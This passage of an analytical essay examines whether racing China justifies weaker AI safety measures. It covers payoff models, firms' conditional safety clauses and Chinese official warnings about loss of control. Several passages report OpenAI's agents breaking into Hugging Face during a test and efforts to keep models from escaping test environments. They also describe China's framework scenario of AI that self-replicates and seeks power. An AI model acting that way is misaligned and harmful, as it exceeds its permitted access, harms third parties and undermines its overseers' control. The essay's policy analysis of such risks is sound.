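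When K is between 360 and 1,590, the game is an *assurance game*, in which each side does best by matching the other and both prefer that everyone be careful. This matters for diplomacy because each side will keep a promise to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma such a promise is worthless unless someone enforces it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI and collects the first mover's prize. When the prize outweighs the perceived risk, countries tend to accelerate. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This resembles the move from one game to the other in the worked example.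 However, the model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so it leaves out the case where one side misjudges what the other believes.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both build get 1 each. A state that builds alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should build only if it is more than 89% sure that the other will, so even quite imperfect inspections could keep both from building. But this result depends on the assumption that building superintelligence alone is nearly as bad as building it in a race, which a supporter of racing would dispute.

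Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these payoffs a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains a point if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival would still give it a reason to race. The payoffs alone therefore do not refute the argument for racing, and their case depends on the further claim that holding back changes what the rival does. They also leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than defeat, which would strengthen their case.

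Roussel and colleagues include that possibility and find the same pattern as in the worked example. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt that superintelligence is feasible, their formulas make the race a prisoner's dilemma until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should hold back whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if the prize is smaller or if the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

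### War, and choices other than racing

In their October 2026 article, Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or AI might escape everyone's control. The worked example leaves out war, which could come about in several ways. Faster automation of weapons shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe they would win. And a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack first.

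Katzke and Futerman think this last danger follows from the argument for racing. If superintelligence would let America disarm China, then China has every reason to stop the project by force. America would avoid the danger only if China failed to notice the project or thought it could win the race, and a race that close would leave no time for safety. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But they note that America risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

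Even a small risk of war changes the result. If mutual racing added a 1% chance of a war as bad as losing control, the limit on K against a racing rival would fall from about 1,590 to about 1,000. The drop is large because joining an existing race otherwise adds only 1.6 percentage points of danger in the example.

The example also allows only two choices, but real governments have others. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with rivals, since no state wants another to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that, instead of racing or restricting the pace, America make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that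 it can cope whoever builds AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation may become possible when a model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Someone can accept that racing is dangerous and still recommend it because they think a country can be careful only once it is ahead. Aschenbrenner made this argument as part of his case for a sprint. He proposed that America "cash in" some of its lead for extra safety work while AI was rapidly improving itself, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

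Anthropic makes a similar case. It thinks America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when America is well ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this idea in an early mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without disaster, where e measures the enmity between them.

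Suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader avoids disaster only 30% of the time if the enmity is 1, and 60% of the time if it is 0.5.

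A bigger lead allows more caution, but greater hostility offsets this. A policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave the leader no more careful than before.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about how the danger changes when more teams join a race. Their formula supports Anthropic's view on the size of the lead. Ding's other objection, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, fits the formula better. Losing that cooperation would be especially harmful if the chips could one day help verify an agreement.

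Most of Ding's rebuttal questions whether the contest is as urgent as Anthropic says. Ding notes that Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 before the company's paper moved the date to 2028, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. Ding's own research found that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for example, changed armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics. The joke is now less convincing than the history, because AI coding agents already do a crucial share of AI engineering. But a technology can improve fast and still spread slowly. If Ding is right that armies take decades to absorb such technologies, a lead in AI is worth less.

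Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that speed helps safety research. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of capability before new ones replace them. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if the developer cannot stop without losing the race.

The argument about leads is also in tension with the claim that the rival is racing. If two evenly matched countries both race, neither gets a lead it can use. The argument works best for a country that is already ahead, but such a country may have no need to race. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, suppose the leader would win an equal contest 90% of the time, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The laggard will race whatever the leader does, but the leader still does better to pause, because it wins about two times in three even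 if it pauses while the laggard races. The rival does refuse to slow down in this case, but racing is still the wrong response. Nobody knows whether America's present lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more, is large enough to make pausing the better choice.

### Has anyone spent a lead on caution?

The argument also assumes that the winner will choose to slow down once it is ahead. In the worked example at K = 1,000, racing against a careful rival is a mistake, worth −12 compared with 29 for not racing. But the racer might use its lead to restore full caution before finishing, which would cut its risk from 10% to 2%. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance that it will do so is above about 58%, and even this figure favors racing by assuming that the delay never makes it lose.

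The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to building one, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. America was then the only nuclear power for four years. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and America went on making bombs.

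AI companies offer a few small examples. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023, when it was ahead of its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners so that they could fix their systems first. Firefox's makers repaired more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public, so defenders had about two months to prepare. Both companies delayed a release, which is easier than delaying the development of the next model. The six-week training delay that Anthropic reported this autumn is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, though it is a small fraction of a 12-month lead.

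OpenAI provides a counterexample. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without providing that share.

Governments would face a harder choice than companies, because a state that has told its public it must win will find it awkward to stop while it is winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to stop, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Delays of two months and six weeks show that a leader can give up a little of its lead for caution, but they don't make it more likely than not that a government would give up most of its lead.

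## Does racing justify weaker safety measures?

A government that has decided to race can build power plants, recruit foreign researchers and keep its best chips at home. None of that requires testing its models less. So anyone who wants to drop a safety measure because of China has to show that racing requires dropping that particular measure.

A rule might require companies to test each new frontier model for two months before releasing it. Dropping that rule to help America race makes sense only if the testing takes companies significant time or money, and if the American lead is small enough for this to matter. There must also be no way to protect the lead that sacrifices less, and the benefit of the extra speed must outweigh the danger added by skipping the tests. These conditions might hold for a two-month test but not for a law that protects whistleblowers. Yet politicians who cite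 China often object to regulation in general.

### Which rules people oppose by citing China

The White House made the general case in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how the plan called for cutting "red tape". The plan also told officials to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Removing those references has little to do with China, since it does not speed up AI training.

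Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI widely. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do what its operators intend. He asserted this outright for military AI as a whole, but the balance must differ between a program that translates manuals and one that picks targets.

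Witnesses at Senate hearings have usually been less blunt. According to Abiri, the technology industry's leading trade group warned in 2023 that too much regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models "without huge barriers". At the 2025 hearing where Senator Cruz promised to outrace China, Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which implies that such regulation is possible.

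The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest case of people citing China to oppose actual rules. The head of a technology trade organisation called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

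The lobbyist complained that the rules differ from state to state. If that is the problem, one strict federal law would solve it as well as having no law at all. In 2025, Google asked the White House for federal rules on frontier models to replace those of the states. The moratorium, by contrast, would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

It would also have treated very different laws alike. Colorado's AI Act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people to assess every year whether it discriminates. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the biggest AI developers, and mainly make them publish safety policies and report serious incidents. The argument about China is stronger against Colorado's law, because a hospital that fears the paperwork may never adopt AI, and China hopes to win by using AI widely. But Colorado's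 law has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the argument is weaker against the California and New York laws, which address it.

Abiri grants that national security matters most and asks whether deregulation improves it. That would require that a lead lasts, that regulation really holds companies back, and that the security gains outweigh the new dangers. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

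Some of the speed America gains by dropping safeguards will also help China. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson give an example of how this happens. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it four months later. This evidence ends in early 2025, though, and a year later Chinese executives were warning that the American lead was growing.

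The evidence on the second assumption is mostly about pollution. Abiri cites studies which found that environmental rules did little harm to competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology, and argues that such rules helped create Tesla and BYD. By analogy, AI safety rules might produce better safety technology. They might also increase customers' trust in AI, but neither effect would necessarily help a country train the next model sooner.

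Abiri argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to its enemies. For example, if laboratories that make DNA to order stop checking what their customers request, an AI model that can help design a virus becomes more dangerous, whichever country built it.

China's government has weighed similar trade-offs. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Someone in Beijing could therefore make the same argument as Americans do, with the countries swapped.

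### How much do safety rules cost?

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much safety measures would slow America down in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten. He starts from his estimate that America has ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.

Alexander then estimates what laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities, and he guesses that their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. Training a model like GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. AI lab employees told him that delay, staffing and added complexity would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits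 and chip location tracking, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next. America's tenfold advantage would then fall to about 9.8-fold.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then a 2% rise in costs shortens the lead by three to six days. If Alexander's estimate is five times too low and the cost is 10%, America loses two weeks to a month. Safety rules would have to double the cost of training to shorten the lead by four to seven months.

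Alexander also compares safety rules with chip exports. Projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest that selling advanced chips freely to China would cut America's advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by eight to seventeen months. Restricting chip sales would therefore protect the lead with much less sacrifice than dropping safety rules. Alexander notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, fought safety regulation while trying to loosen controls on chip exports. Sacks's side argues that selling chips to China discourages it from making its own. Alexander finds this naive, because China has long wanted to make its own chips and would use American ones in the meantime.

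Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He mainly objects that compliance slows the whole company. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks they slow the business by much more than 2.5% because everyone else has to wait for them. Rules could also put off the young researchers labs most want to hire.

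This is plausible, but Krishnan does not measure the slowdown. He also concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. One reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build the technology with some care and that many have chosen to work at Anthropic.

Krishnan's second objection is that regulation tends to grow. He gives the examples of finance after the 2008 crisis and aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander, however, uses the same attacks to argue for light regulation. He says governments overreact to disasters, so light rules that prevent one could save the industry from heavy rules later. Both of Krishnan's examples began with a disaster, which rather supports Alexander.

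Krishnan also thinks the answer depends on too many unknowns for a single estimate. He lists five, including how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to make it safe and how soon China could catch up. Giving each one four possible settings produces 1,024 possible worlds. Krishnan had the AI model Claude choose the probabilities, and he does not claim that the result is accurate. Safety rules do the most damage in the worlds where AI improves itself, the race is close enough for every month to matter, and the rules really do slow American companies down. Krishnan does not put much weight on AI improving itself without human help, but that possibility is harder to set aside now that the companies discuss it as a present concern.

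In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI described how it was trying to prevent a repeat in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Systems that watch the models for signs of misbehaviour were using computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

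This is far more than 1% or 2%, so Krishnan was right that serious safety work can be expensive. But no law required OpenAI to do this work, and Alexander was estimating the cost of laws that mostly require testing and disclosure. His figure may still be about right for those. OpenAI also incurred some of the expense because it had been less careful earlier. If stronger barriers around its test systems would have prevented the break-in, the company later lost the time it had saved by not building them, and Hugging Face was harmed as well.

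### Two months of testing

The effect of a testing rule depends on whether the company stops work during testing. Suppose America's lead is six months, in line with Anthropic's estimate of several months or more, and each country finishes a new generation of models every six months. Suppose also that America requires two months of testing for each generation and China requires none.

If American companies test in series, finishing the tests on one generation before starting the next, each generation takes eight months instead of six. America loses two months of its lead with each generation, and has none left after three generations, or two years.

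If American developers have one team test each generation of models while another builds the next, they still finish a generation every six months but release it two months later. America's lead in released models falls to four months and stays there, while its lead in the laboratory remains six months.

| Lead at the start | Testing in series: lead is gone after | Testing in parallel: lead in released models |
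|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 years | 4 months |
| 18 months | 6 years | 16 months |

So safety rules that sound the same in a speech can do ruinous harm or fairly little. Testing in parallel may set America back by less than the two months, because Chinese companies learn from American releases. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. If America releases a model two months later, Chinese companies have to wait two months longer to copy it.

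Testing in parallel protects against dangers that begin when the public gets the model, such as criminals using it to plan attacks, but not against harm the model causes during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The next generation may also inherit a fault that the testers have not found yet. Some precautions therefore require pausing development. OpenAI's two-week pause was about 8% of a six-month lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay this autumn was about 23%. A company could accept either delay once, but not for every model.

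Whether a precaution is worth a two-month delay depends on how much danger it removes. In the payoff model from the previous section, with K at 1,000, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of a safe victory by ten points. The delay would have to lower America's chances of winning considerably to outweigh that.

### Clauses that let a company match a careless rival

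The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to use. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other company and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

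The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. If a Chinese company publicly releases a model that will explain how to make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that one, and OpenAI's refusal to help does less to prevent an attack. But the reasoning fails for loss of control. If one uncontrolled system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones together have a chance of nearly 10%. A rival's recklessness does not justify a company taking the same risk, because that adds to the total danger.

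The clause also limits how far safeguards can fall, though perhaps not by much. For example, two careful companies might have safeguards that score 8 and 7 out of 10, while a careless one scores 3. If both careful companies had clauses like OpenAI's, both could drop to 4. The requirement not to increase the overall risk might prevent that, but each company judges for itself whether it has met that requirement.

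Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the most dangerous level. Since May, the company has also had a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. A company can relax its own promises because of a competitor, but not its legal obligations.

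Google's position is looser than OpenAI's. In the second version of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its recommended security as "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply". It also warned that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause requires a competitor to have done something dangerous, whereas Google might decline to adopt its protocols because competitors had made no similar promise.

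The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It presents the protocols as the company's "current understanding of and approach for" dealing with severe risks, which seems to fall short of a promise. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judged it an improvement overall but thought it still relied on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

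Anthropic made the biggest change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

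The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

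Anthropic has replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. In all other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

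Under these clauses, a statement by someone at the company that Chinese laboratories are reckless, which was previously only an opinion, can determine which rules the company has to follow.

OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it cannot tell whether a competitor is being careless, whereas Anthropic's promise to match its competitors does not apply if it cannot tell whether they are being careful. Companies know little about each other's safety work, and American companies know even less about Chinese laboratories, so they will usually be uncertain. A vague belief that China doesn't take the danger seriously would not satisfy OpenAI's clause, which requires evidence about a particular model's safeguards, but it could be enough to keep Anthropic's commitment from taking effect.

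Anthropic still has its unconditional list, which includes the filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Companies have also recently been more careful than their clauses require. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed down without that help, at least for a matter of weeks. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a way to make this easier. Laboratories would agree on capability thresholds, and none would pass one until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

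### Measures that hardly slow anyone down

Some precautions are worth taking even if China takes none. The best example is protecting models from theft. A spy who steals a finished model gets everything the race was supposed to deny China, so the more ruthless the rival seems, the stronger the case for good security. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models, and Alexander calls this the strictest rule on AI cybersecurity so far. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress. Those points may make the rule less useful, but they do not make it a handicap in the race. Arbel and Tokson, however, think the companies' defences often could not stop hackers working for a government.

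Safety advocates want chip tracking because it could help verify a future pause, but it would also make it harder to smuggle chips to China.

Reporting accidents is riskier for a company, because it may show attackers where its weaknesses are while everyone else benefits from the warning. But this risk is the same whether or not Chinese leaders take the dangers of AI seriously, and a company can reduce it by reporting to its own government in confidence. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that even the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other. Neither wants an attack by AI agents to spread through software and supply chains that both use, so each has reason to help contain one. America could do this without slowing down or sharing its best models.

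In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to require AI developers to secure their systems. OpenAI could also have a commercial reason for this, since rules that bind all developers would impose the same costs on its competitors.

Some security measures slow AI development more than others. Securing a finished model slows it little, but to keep a capable model from breaking out of its test environment, OpenAI had to stop many of its experiments until it had moved them to safer systems.

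Testing can also delay a model's release, depending on the result. Finding out whether a model can break into a power grid takes some staff and computing power, and a government that plans to use the model in its own army needs to know anyway. If the model can't do it, the company has lost almost nothing. If it can, someone has to decide whether to hold the model back. What China would do with the extra time doesn't matter much until that point.

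## What Chinese official documents say about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have warned publicly since at least 2023 that AI could escape human control, in more detail each year. Most of the documents containing these warnings are not binding, so their influence depends largely on who wrote them. A speech by Xi Jinping creates no legal duty, but officials throughout the government study it and copy it into their own plans. Companies are free to ignore a technical committee's document, even if it is far more precise.

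The vocabulary is also ambiguous. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent runaway systems, keep out hackers or protect the Communist Party's rule. Lee, who works at an American think tank concerned with technological competition, also asks whose control Xi means by "human control".

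### Xi and the Politburo

Outsiders see only state media summaries of Politburo study sessions, but these are a good guide to the Party's line. At the April 2025 session, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, found this much more specific than earlier official statements and more forward-leaning than Xi's remarks at the 2018 session. But the headline of Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is about self-reliance, practical applications and orderly development.

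Xi went further in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo session.

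The rest of the speech shows that Xi wants AI to advance as well as remain under control. He made four recommendations. The first was to encourage innovation, open-source AI and wider use of the technology, and safety came second. In the same passage as "human control", he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls. He also wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". He asked for better control of AI but gave no hint of wanting to slow its development.

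Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long said that AI should be "controllable", using the word to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power. But Xi distinguished the "inherent" risks of AI from its "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks this could reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves.

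Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a real change of emphasis. Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks, if at all. Lu thinks they saw the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, and took those dangers more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. If so, their concern may keep growing as Chinese AI improves. Lu also offers a less flattering explanation, that a country seeking to lead global governance has to show it shares other countries' fears.

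Other leaders have used similar language. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI, and also spoke about disruption to jobs, threats to security and ethical lapses, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that unchecked competition was a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people neglect. He said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. He also compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, an image that President Biden's science adviser had used in 2023.

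### The Five-Year Plan and the state security minister

China's legislature approved the current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Such plans direct officials and public money but do not usually impose duties on companies. The Party had set the plan's direction in October 2025 with recommendations that called for a nationwide push to apply AI, followed by one sentence on improving AI laws, policies, standards and ethics. The recommendations also listed AI among a dozen or so fields, from nuclear energy to the deep sea, in which China should strengthen its national security.

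A companion report from the state planning commission was slightly more definite. It called for progress on AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The government's annual work report also added new language on AI governance. None of this language singles out catastrophic risk.

Chinese policy is much more concrete about adopting AI than about safety. Lee describes the government's "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials can face consequences for missing those targets. Beijing has published no comparable target for safety, such as a share of frontier models that must pass a test for dangerous abilities.

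In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, set out the security services' view in a journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. His ministry spies abroad and polices political dissent at home. He listed six categories of risk, starting with the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (quoted in Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to mass-produce political rumours. According to Lee, he also thought a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

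Chen also warned about cyberattacks and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The summary published with David Cowhig's translation of the article also mentions espionage and the use of AI to create weapons.

A large cyberattack or a new weapon could be a catastrophe, so Chen takes some catastrophic risks seriously. But he mostly fears what other people will do with AI, and an official who fears American models has a reason to want better Chinese ones. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown. He told officials to treat innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects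 US calls to slow development* (Rao, 14 September 2026) covers both Chen's warnings and Beijing's rejection of a slowdown.

### What China has told other governments

The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a declaration of principles with no legal force, is the basis for most of China's diplomacy on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the initiative's support for discussing an international institution within the United Nations to govern AI. The initiative also calls for AI to always remain under human control and, in a point aimed at Washington, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

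MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It compiled its list to show that China would cooperate, so the list is a poor guide to how often Chinese officials talk this way. The quotations are real, however, and some are striking. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In the same speech, he accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony.

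In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. This is the clearest statement on catastrophic risk that China and the United States have both signed, but it commits them to little beyond further discussion.

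At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could evade human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign. The Seoul text was also voluntary, so a wish to avoid binding obligations is unlikely to explain the refusal. China may have objected to the thresholds, or to a process that Western governments were leading.

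China issued its own Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The text is in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" and puts development before danger. The Foreign Ministry used it to renew China's call for a widely recognised framework for safety governance. Like China's 2023 initiative, the plan is not binding.

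### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official account of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from a lower-level state body, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 has published three versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and none is mandatory.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 to put the Foreign Ministry's initiative into practice. The framework says it cannot rule out a future AI that would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this as the first time a Chinese AI safety framework explicitly set out such a scenario. The framework also warns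 that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that the first version worked more like a declaration of goals and principles.

In September 2025, TC260 made the scenario more specific in version 2.0, which described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which an AI would acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. The new version also added a principle on trusted application and preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, noted that version 2.0 offered technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

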